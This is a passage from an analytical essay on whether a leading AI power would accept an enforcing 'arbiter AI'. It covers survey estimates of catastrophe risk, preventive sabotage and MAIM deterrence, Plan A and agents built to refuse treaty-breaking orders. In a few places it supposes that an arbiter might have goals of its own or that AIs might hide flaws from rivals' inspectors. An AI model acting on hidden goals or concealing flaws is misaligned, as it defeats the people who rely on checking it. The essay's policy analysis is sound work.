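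Others think the danger is too small to matter. If *q* were 1 percent, removing it would create a surplus of only about 100 units out of 10,000, and a slightly unreliable arbiter could easily cause a larger loss. Companies may be racing without believing this. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

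### How likely a catastrophe is

Expert estimates vary widely, partly because they refer to different events. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert estimates, from a survey in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. If AI progresses rapidly until 2030, the median estimate is 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent.

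An older survey, from 2023, asked AI researchers how likely human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority of researchers raised the mean by giving very large numbers.

Some prominent people in the field are in that minority. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who said 20 percent in 2023. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects more recent statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI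 and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. These are personal judgements from people who chose to speak publicly, so they are weak evidence of what most experts think.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. This finding is less alarming than it looks, because the paper's examples of a catastrophe include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a leading state could survive with its lead intact.

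None of these figures is *q*, because none of the surveys asked about a race between rivals or compared it with an enforced agreement. The closest comparison is between rapid and slow progress, for which the median risks by 2100 differ by eight percentage points. Suppose a race carried the 10 percent risk, a deal carried the 2 percent risk, and any catastrophe was a total loss. A linear leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would want about 8,300 units to sign, and the surplus would be about 800. Counting every catastrophe as a total loss overstates the harm from one that most people survive, but the calculation leaves out disasters in which people lose control of their future without dying. If the same leader shared Irving's estimate and expected the deal to remove the danger entirely, it would sign for 4,500 units.

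## What rivals can do to a leader before it wins

A laggard can also attack the leader's AI programme, and the threat of attack changes what the leader can expect if it refuses a deal.

A state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be much weaker later. If the laggard concludes that the leader will soon be able to dominate it permanently, it compares that future with the likely harm from acting now, which might include a war. If acting looks better, it has to act soon, because there will be nothing useful left to attack after the leader has won. Promises from the leader don't help much, for the reasons Fearon and Powell gave.

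Let *s* be the chance that an attack wipes out the leader's advantage and *w* the chance that it starts a full-scale war. The laggard gains by attacking if

(1 − *w*) × [*s* · u(level race) + (1 − *s*) · u(present race)] + *w* · u(war) > u(present race)

In Forethought's contest for 10,000 units, with logarithmic values and a leader that has a 90 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 0.4 to the laggard. A race with equal odds would be worth 2. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of working and a war would be no worse than losing the race, the laggard should attack as long as the chance of war is below 67 percent. If a war would be as bad as winning is good, that limit falls to 15 percent. Most of the disagreement about preventive attack is about how a government would compare war with losing the race.

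The threat matters to the leader even if its chance of success is modest. Suppose *s* is 0.5, *w* is 0.1, a war leaves both sides with nothing and both have linear values. The leader's prospects fall from 9,000 units to 6,300, and the laggard's rise from 1,000 to 2,700. Sabotage alone moves 2,000 units from the leader's outside option to the laggard's. The surplus of 1,000 units from an agreement comes entirely from avoiding the risk of war. With logarithmic values, the least the leader would accept to sign would fall from 3,981 units to about 330.

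### Would anyone attack?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a state would use force to stop a rival's AI programme. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Destroying the programme may not be feasible. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks as harmless as training software. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see a rival's AIs rapidly improving themselves.

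Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* develops a framework for judging when AGI might tempt states into preventive war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

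The nuclear record fits that finding. Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. When governments did strike, as Israel did against an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and America did against Iranian sites in 2025, the stronger side attacked a country without nuclear weapons. It would be much rarer for a laggard to attack a nuclear-armed leader. But a laggard that expects the leader to attack it has one more reason to want an arbiter.

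### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage already deters the leading powers from using AI to bid for dominance. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state that made such a bid would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of its AI or lost it, so they would disable the project before it finished. They might start with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and in the worst case strike data centres or threaten other targets.

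Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this standoff to stay stable without deliberate effort. They want states to say in advance what they would treat as a bid for dominance, to build large data centres away from cities, and to agree not to fortify them. The last proposal imitates the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their own defences so that each stayed vulnerable. They also suggest AI inspectors and "joint off-switches", which would let several states stop a project together.

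A joint off-switch is already a large part of an arbiter. The parties would still have to decide when to use it, but the leader would trade the risk that a rival sabotages it at any time, based on a guess, for the risk of a shutdown under agreed rules. A leader that took MAIM seriously might welcome that trade, particularly if the same rules protected it from attack while it complied.

The strongest criticism is that AI lacks the clear trigger that made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A commenter on their article defends the proposal by suggesting a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, an effort the commenter expects to take months and be visible to rivals. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence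 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states can observe each other's progress that reliably. A state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

Sabotage might also fail, or work only briefly. A developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. An attack on AI facilities could also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders could reasonably prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would be a bluff.

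Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that stabilising measures could turn the motive to sabotage into deterrence. They are probably right that rivals would have a strong motive to sabotage the leader, but that doesn't make a project easier to find or an attack on it more likely to succeed.

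These objections weaken the case for MAIM as a stable peace more than they weaken the leader's reason to negotiate. A standoff between nuclear powers needs retaliation to be close to certain. A leader deciding whether to sign only needs to think that a serious attack is fairly likely, and confusion about red lines makes an accidental war more likely too. Two RAND publications propose alternatives to relying on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, while Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever AI a rival develops. If laggards could do the same, they would have less reason to attack. The leader would also gain less by winning, so it would give up less by accepting an arbiter.

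### The case for racing as a case for war

Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and apply them to China. If an American project would end China's ability to deter an attack, a rational and well-informed Chinese government would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might launch a limited strike, judging that it could prevent escalation and that the risk was better than permanent insecurity. In one war game they cite, the runners-up in a race to very powerful AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

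Katzke and Futerman see three ways a leader might race without much risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the leader would not need to race either. The leader might keep its progress secret, though that is difficult with such a large project. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which requires a close race and leaves the leader no spare time for safety. Spying poses a similar dilemma, because rivals will keep up if they can steal the leader's models and will have more reason to attack if they can't.

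A fourth way out is that a rival might understand the danger and still not attack, because it fears retaliation more. The United States can therefore believe both assumptions and race anyway, if it expects its nuclear weapons to deter an attack until it has won. *The Manhattan Trap* shows that racing carries a risk of war, but the size of that risk depends on how well deterrence holds in the last months of the race.

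Katzke and Futerman conclude, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* does, that the main obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that imperfect verification would be enough and enforcement would hardly be necessary. But a leader that valued racing alone at 9 would need to see more than a one in two chance that its rival would hold back, and one that valued it above 10 would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

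### Reassuring rivals

A leader might try to reassure its rivals instead of stopping. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not destroy their independence, even if AI made this easy. They see two general problems. Any penalty that matters today may be trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and a government that is sincere today may change its mind or lose office.

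One model, adapted from Fearon's work on signalling, has two kinds of leader. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating its rival, while an aggressive one gains *V*, and the rival can't tell which it faces. The rival can fight now, which harms both sides, or wait and risk a worse outcome.

In this model, a leader gains nothing by making a visible sacrifice up front. Suppose it dismantled some weapons, at great expense, to prove its good faith. An aggressive leader would be willing to do the same, because avoiding an attack now is worth even more to a state that plans to dominate later. The sacrifice also doesn't change the leader's reasons for keeping or breaking its word afterward.

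Tying one's hands works differently because the leader is penalized only if it breaks its promise. Even an aggressive leader will keep its word if the penalty, *m*, is at least *V*. The penalty might be public disgrace, or a clash with Congress if a law already required congressional approval for a first strike. Patell and Guest doubt that these would be enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states can't punish a country that no longer needs them.

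Forethought's example shows how hard it is to make the penalty big enough. A leader that had promised its rival half of the 10,000 units would gain 5,000 by breaking its word after winning. Today it has only 10 units, so it could hand over everything it owns as a deposit and still profit by cheating.

One proposal would avoid part of this problem. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. The chips would serve as a deposit that grows with the AI economy, and the United States could keep using them. An aggressive leader might try to capture the chips, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

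The leader may not need to reassure a rival completely. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the leader would get one, and a 50 percent chance that the leader would use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined chance is 15 percent, so the rival will wait unless it thinks losing its independence this way would be more than about seven times as bad as fighting now. If modest promises and laws halved the last of the three estimates, the threshold would rise to about 13 times as bad. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic than the worst case, and they think several weak measures together might be enough.

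Accepting an arbiter is a stronger version of the same move. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes domination impossible rather than just harder, and a working arbiter would be one. It would bind the leader's successors. It would also bind the laggard, giving the leader protection from sabotage that its own promises could not. *Demonstrating Restraint* covers only steps that the United States could take alone, but suggests that agreements between several countries might allow stronger ones.

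But an arbiter shares the weaknesses of other foreclosure guarantees. The laggard would have to believe that the leader had no secret AI outside the system and that permitted AIs could not design weapons or successors that escaped the rules. An automatic penalty may also need states to cooperate. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint by one party could restore United Nations sanctions without a new vote in favour. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An arbiter with its own means of enforcement would not depend on such recognition, but that is also why it is so much to ask of a leader. A leader that only wants to avoid being attacked should choose the least demanding reassurance that works, which would be an arbiter only if its rival were very suspicious.

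### Chips, allies and markets

Rivals and allies can pressure a leader without attacking anything. Training and running advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and their supply chain has a few bottlenecks. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status could already bring China and the United States to war. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea made their cooperation conditional on an arbiter, an American leader would struggle to keep expanding.

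They are unlikely to act together in this way. All of them except Taiwan are treaty allies of the United States, Taiwan depends on American weapons, and each might prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. So far the United States has mostly used their position against China, by persuading them to join its export controls. The closest allies could still ask for a share of control over the technology in return for continued help, which would harm them much less than a boycott.

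China has leverage of its own because it processes most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping new export controls on them. Within weeks, China agreed to suspend those controls for a year, and in return the United States agreed to suspend a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This shows that a laggard can win concessions on technology from a leader without using force, although suspending one rule is a much smaller concession than accepting joint control of AI.

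Access to markets matters most to companies. A developer that needs foreign customers to pay for its next data centre can't ignore a group of governments that would shut it out of their markets. But a developer or state that expects to dominate the world economy in two years may care little about next year's exports if it can borrow against its prospects.

All these measures work slowly. An embargo stops new chips from arriving but leaves the installed ones running, so it hurts a leader that needs several more years of growth much more than one that needs six months. Leaders can also prepare, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise the United States to make advanced chips at home because of the risk to Taiwan. Doing so would protect the country from a blockade and from conditions set by an allied supplier.

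### Paying laggards to stay out

Laggards have some power over the leader because they can keep racing. *The IAEA Solution*, a GovAI draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

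Two states accumulate knowledge through costly research that yields discoveries at random. Any discovery might produce transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

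In one worked example, the bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, but not so valuable that no bargain is possible. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up even if the leader shares nothing.

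Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach, because they widen the range of leads at which the leader will share. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing to a quarter of its original value, the bargain failed at every size of lead, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share.

A leader may be able to get a laggard to stop its research by sharing knowledge, even when paying cash would fail. If the leader pays the laggard to do no research, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing just before that point. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning repeats back to the start, so neither side makes the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the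 deal. In some cases the deal can hold even if the laggard could do research in secret, because that research may not be worth the expense and the risk of accidents.

Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Soviet draft barred other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Those countries objected, and several could have built a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers added a commitment to share peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could make them. But alliances and security guarantees explain part of that restraint, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help made recipients more likely to seek weapons.

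In this bargain the leader still wins, and the laggard accepts certain defeat in return for a steady supply of older technology. Nothing in the model restrains the winner afterwards. A leader would much prefer this bargain to an arbiter, but a laggard that mainly fears being dominated would not, so the bargain suits rivals that can accept coming second.

### When the leverage runs out

The leader's refusal to share at a gap of three is one case of a general problem for laggards. Sabotage that delays the leader by three months cancels a three-month lead but barely shortens a two-year one. As a laggard's prospects get worse, it is more tempted to attack, but an attack would help it less. Laggards probably have the most leverage shortly before the leader can no longer be caught, when the danger is clear and a setback to the leader would still matter.

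The leader can shorten the period in which rivals can act against it, or conceal its progress until that period ends. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States protects its AI facilities, hides its progress and commits to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated standoff. It also preserves the chance of outright victory.

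Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting a data centre underground to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long. Rivals could watch the work and interfere with it, and the construction would reveal the leader's intentions years in advance. Secrecy is a better option if the decisive step is an improvement in software, because the leader could make it inside existing data centres without changing how they look from outside.

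## Why the leader might want an enforcer and not just a promise, a pause or a balance of power

A leader that wants its rivals to slow down, or to leave it alone, has options that require it to give up less than an arbiter would. It could promise restraint, or pause development under inspection. It could let rivals grow alongside it while each side stays vulnerable to the other. It could merge its research with theirs, or build AI agents that refuse to break a treaty. An arbiter is worth the extra sacrifice only if it can do something these arrangements can't.

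### What a leader gains by tying its own hands

A party can benefit from giving up some of its freedom. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that textbooks count the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his victim. The victim would gladly promise not to go to the police, but would have no reason to keep that promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do it in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can reveal it if the victim talks. A leader approaching a decisive advantage has a similar problem, because it can promise the laggard safety, but the laggard will have no way to make it keep that promise later.

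Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied the same idea to English kings in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend to them and often repaid late, so few people lent willingly. After the revolution of 1688, the crown accepted much tighter control of its finances by Parliament, whose side had already removed two kings that century. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s. Economic historians dispute how much of this the new limits explain, since borrowing stayed expensive for decades. William III also needed to borrow for a war with France, whereas a leader that expects to outgrow every rival may not want anything they could offer.

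If the leader wants something from the laggard, such as an end to its racing, it can offer much less if the laggard trusts it to deliver. Suppose the leader in Forethought's contest for 10,000 units has a 60 percent chance of winning, and both sides have logarithmic values. The laggard would stop racing for a guaranteed 40 units. If it thinks the leader is only 80 percent likely to deliver, and expects to end up with one unit otherwise, it needs an offer of 100. At 50 percent it needs about 1,585, and at 40 percent it needs all 10,000. An enforcer that guaranteed the leader's promise would therefore let the leader offer far less than it would have to if the laggard only half believed it.

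The leader gives up almost nothing by making a promise, so the laggard will discount it. A promise also does nothing to restrain the laggard. Daniel Kokotajlo suggests in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that restraint by the leader might slow the laggard anyway. He would have American companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. He thinks Chinese developers would slow down too, because so many of their ideas come from American products, leaks and spying. This seems right for a laggard that mostly copies, but it stops being true once the laggard catches up and has nothing left to copy.

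### A pause that governments have to defend

A verified pause binds both sides in principle and reveals few of the leader's secrets. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, by Kokotajlo's team, explains that verifying a ban on large-scale AI research requires only chip declarations and physical inspections. Inspectors don't have to read any code, so the leader's existing methods can stay secret.

A pause on frontier AI would deprive everyone of the economic growth and medicines that the paused models could have produced. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, contrast this with nuclear disarmament, which frees money for schools and hospitals. If the leader has a larger AI industry than a laggard, it would lose more from a pause.

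As with the MIRI treaty, some government would still have to act when inspectors found cheating. Inspections may be enough for a laggard that only needs reassurance that the leader has stopped too, but not for the laggard in the "Subversion" outcome, which races because the leader is holding back. The leader can see that laggard catching up and still find every response too dangerous. An arbiter that could switch off the laggard's chips would stop it, so the leader could be careful without the laggard catching up.

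### Plan A: growing together, with each side exposed

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed alternative to both a pause and an arbiter. The team recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones, and the team expects them to find 98.5 percent of those. The chips go into licensed data centres that both sides audit. Both countries follow a shared limit on how capable AI may become, and they raise it at the same rate. Developers must publish nearly all their research as they do it. Each country polices its own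 companies while the others watch, since there is no global regulator.

Wrecking the deal would mean losing the data centres built under it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that new American chips might stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would need codes from America. A cruder safeguard would be for America to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada. Each side could then seize the other's machines without firing missiles at the other's home territory, though the owners would presumably destroy the chips before losing them. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

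The plan would take away much of the leader's advantage. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, puts the United States' share of computing power at 80 percent before the deal and China's at 8 percent. By 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 percent, so a tenfold advantage has shrunk to less than twofold. The leader also loses its lead in algorithms. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a member of METR's staff welcomes research transparency but expects that it would require strong-arming companies into wiping out enormously valuable intellectual property. Kokotajlo himself guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

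Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China to a deal but lead Washington to reject it. A deal that kept America decisively ahead, he writes, would look to Beijing like containment. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) complains more generally that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to prevent their enforcement. That is an argument against signing a weak agreement, and a leader that believed it would have more reason to insist on an enforcer that China couldn't pressure.

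An arbiter could also reduce how much of the leader's algorithmic progress leaks. *AI 2040 transparency plan* very roughly estimates that 67 percent would leak under full openness. The estimate falls to 14 percent if researchers and auditors work inside a sealed data centre and can never leave. An AI inspector could stay inside permanently, whereas people who go home remember the methods they saw. But the laggard would then have to trust a verdict it couldn't check, and avoiding that is much of the purpose of Plan A's openness.

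### Who decides, and who pulls the trigger

Plan A leaves disputes to bargaining. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. This frightens American regulators but not Chinese ones, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a joint ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that states sign agreements precisely to replace such contests with a procedure. Few governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle disputes. Kokotajlo replied that his team had considered adding more structure, and that muddling through with full transparency would still improve on the present.

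An arbiter would supply the missing procedure, and an AI can apply agreed rules to cases that nobody foresaw, which is useful in a fast-moving field. But the parties would first have to agree on the rules. The same critic suspects that any rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. If so, the two would also fail to agree on the arbiter's instructions.

The case for an arbiter is strongest on enforcement. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Davidson points out that the same fear would weaken Plan A. If America broke the deal, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. To stop America from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and America would do the same to China, leaving most of the physical economy in both countries destroyed. So China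 might well decide to keep what it had and race instead.

Based on his figures, the threat also seems to work unevenly. Each country would keep some chips in storage, in the old proportions, so after the destruction America would again have ten times China's computing power. China would therefore worsen its own position by punishing American cheating. America's threat to punish Chinese cheating is more believable, although carrying it out would still be ruinous. Plan A therefore binds the laggard more than the leader, and the laggard has to take much of the leader's promise on trust.

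Davidson's possible fix is for governments to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval if the systems detect a violation. If rivals built and controlled them together, they would have an arbiter with one narrow function.

The arbiter would be hard to replace with a simpler automatic device, because AI offers no trigger as clear as a missile launch. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that outsiders can trust an automatic mechanism if it is simple enough for them to predict its behaviour, and mentions Soviet nuclear controls that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger. An automatic response to AI would need judgement, which would make its behaviour harder to predict.

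Joint control would also make the switch harder to misuse. The critic of Plan A worries that if China's economy depended less on AI chips, China might trigger the destruction simply to weaken America. Under Plan A, only fear of the consequences would stop it. If the chips accepted commands only from the arbiter, neither government could destroy the other's data centres on a pretext.

### A shared laboratory

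Goldstein and Salib propose ending the AI race between the United States and China by giving both countries the same AI. A leading American developer and a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge into a laboratory that both governments fund. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, because the best model is of little use to a country that can run few copies.

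A simple promise to share models would not be credible, they argue, because either country could secretly keep a better model and hand over an inferior one. A joint laboratory avoids this problem as long as it is the best in the world. Both governments would then know they were at the frontier, and with no gap between them, neither would need to attack the other.

Goldstein and Salib write that peace requires giving up only a shot at ruling the world. A leader with good odds may value that shot highly. Dividing computing power between the two countries would also leave the leader with less. If their shares of inference chips match their shares of the computing power added since 2022, an equal split would cut America's share of the world total from 72 percent to 41 percent.

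Under this proposal, the leader would give up about as much as it would under an arbiter enforcing an even split, but with less protection. The proposal includes no body to stop a government from secretly running a better laboratory, perhaps staffed by people who had learned the joint laboratory's methods. It also doesn't explain what would happen if a country stopped sharing its chips. A strong leader would do better under the bargain that Stafford and Trager studied, in which the leader shares older discoveries and stays ahead, if the laggard agreed to it.

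### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes a less demanding way for a state to bind itself. A treaty-following agent obeys its government except where an order would breach a designated treaty. Suppose the leader has promised the laggard a share of its AI wealth, and an agent manages the payments. If a later government orders the agent to stop paying, it checks the order against the treaty, finds a breach and refuses. If such agents handled most of a government's work, the government would have to replace a large part of the state's machinery to break the treaty.

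The article presents the arbiter as a response to three difficulties: intrusive monitoring, unenforceable promises of future benefits, and agents that exploit loopholes. The leader could keep its computing power, methods and lead, and would give up only the use of its agents for things it had already promised not to do.

But the government that deploys the agents can also retrain them, or keep others that don't follow the treaty. The laggard would have to verify the agents it is shown and rule out any others, so much of the monitoring problem returns. Agents that only refuse to take part in a breach also wouldn't stop one by the other side. American agents that obeyed a limit on AI development would do nothing about a Chinese data centre that exceeded it. For the guarantee to be firm, both governments would have to agree to any change to the agents, and some agents would need authority to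 act against a violator. The two countries would then have built an arbiter out of many smaller systems.

### How reliable the arbiter would have to be

An arbiter might misread the evidence or turn out too weak to enforce its rulings. One party might have tampered with it, or it might have goals of its own. Let *a* be the chance that it works as agreed. The leader does at least as well by consenting as by racing when

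*a* · u(share) + (1 − *a*) · u(failure) ≥ u(racing)

In Forethought's logarithmic example, an even split is worth 3.70, winning the race is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so racing is worth 4*p* to a leader whose chance of winning is *p*. If a failed arbiter is as bad as losing, the leader needs the arbiter's chance of working, *a*, to be at least 4*p*/3.70. That minimum is 0.54 at *p* = 0.5, 0.87 at *p* = 0.8 and 0.97 at *p* = 0.9.

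| What the leader expects | Needed *a* at *p* = 0.5 | Needed *a* at *p* = 0.8 | Needed *a* at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, failure as bad as losing | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Three-quarters of the prize, failure as bad as losing | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Even split, half of all failures only restart the race at the same odds | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Even split, racing carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

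Offering the leader a larger share does little to lower the *a* it requires. If racing carries no shared danger and the arbiter's failure means the leader loses, the leader requires an *a* at least as high as *p*, even if the arbiter promises it everything. Danger in the race lowers the required *a* much more. With a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that is no worse than losing, a leader certain of beating its rivals would accept a half share from an arbiter with *a* above 0.87. Any chance that the arbiter itself causes a catastrophe reduces its actual *a*.

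These figures cover the arbiter's whole life. An arbiter with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has only a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 years, which would be enough for a leader with even odds in the safe race but not for one with *p* = 0.8. A 97 percent chance of lasting 30 years would require an annual failure rate of about 0.1 percent.

Nobody could establish such a rate by testing alone. Even if test failures were exactly like real ones, the parties would need about 100 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the overall risk was below 3 percent. They would also have no earlier arbiter to learn from.

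*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that if several agents of similar capability build an arbitrator together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. But if one side is clearly ahead, its AIs might hide a flaw that the laggard's would miss, so joint construction protects the leader better than it protects the laggard. That makes the leader more willing to sign, but the laggard may then refuse.

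The same post suggests that an arbitrator that only verified commitments and never punished anyone would be easier to accept. But it would need to be far more capable than the parties it judged, and running it might cost more than the bargains it made possible were worth.

### When the extra power is worth having

A leader that can get a cheaper agreement should compare the arbiter with that agreement as well as with racing. Let *h* be the chance that the agreement holds. If both arrangements offer the same share, a collapsed agreement restarts the race and a failed arbiter means losing, the arbiter is better when

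*a* > *h* + (1 − *h*) × u(resumed race) / u(share)

Suppose racing carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the leader starts with *p* = 0.9. A treaty promises an even split but lets the laggard catch up, so if it collapses, *p* is down to 0.6 and the resumed race is worth 1.92 to the leader. If the treaty has an 80 percent chance of holding, the arbiter needs *a* above 0.90, compared with 0.78 when racing is the only alternative. The arbiter has to be more likely to work than the treaty is to hold, because the leader can still win if the treaty collapses. If the treaty has only a 50 percent chance of holding, it is worth slightly less than racing from the start, so the arbiter again needs only 0.78.

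The leader should prefer the treaty when each side would hold back if it could see the other doing so, because inspections can let them see this at much less risk than an arbiter would bring. The leader also has little use for an arbiter if it can make its AI safe before the laggard catches up and needs nothing from the laggard. An arbiter becomes worth considering when the laggard would cheat even if the leader could see it, or when the laggard will give up something valuable only for a promise that still binds the leader after it has become dominant. In both cases, the arbiter is worth considering only if it is reliable enough and the governments are unlikely to carry out the punishments themselves.

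The two approaches can also be used in sequence. Around 2040 in Plan A, governments hand what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer to AIs they have come to trust. People still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them. Each country might be relying on AIs with its own values, so these AIs are not quite an arbiter, but rivals could add joint control at the same stage. By then they would have had years to test the technology, and the leader's advantage would be smaller. If its odds had fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, the reliability it needed in the safe race would have fallen from 0.97 to 0.54. The leader's consent would be hardest to obtain at the beginning, when it had to agree to let its rival catch up.

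## The case that the leader will wait, cheat or break out

A leader that is sure of winning has no reason to sign, and one that signs while unsure will want to leave once it becomes sure. If that is right, an arbiter AI can bind only parties that were never going to dominate anyone. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, and it arises even if the leader fully intends to comply when it signs.

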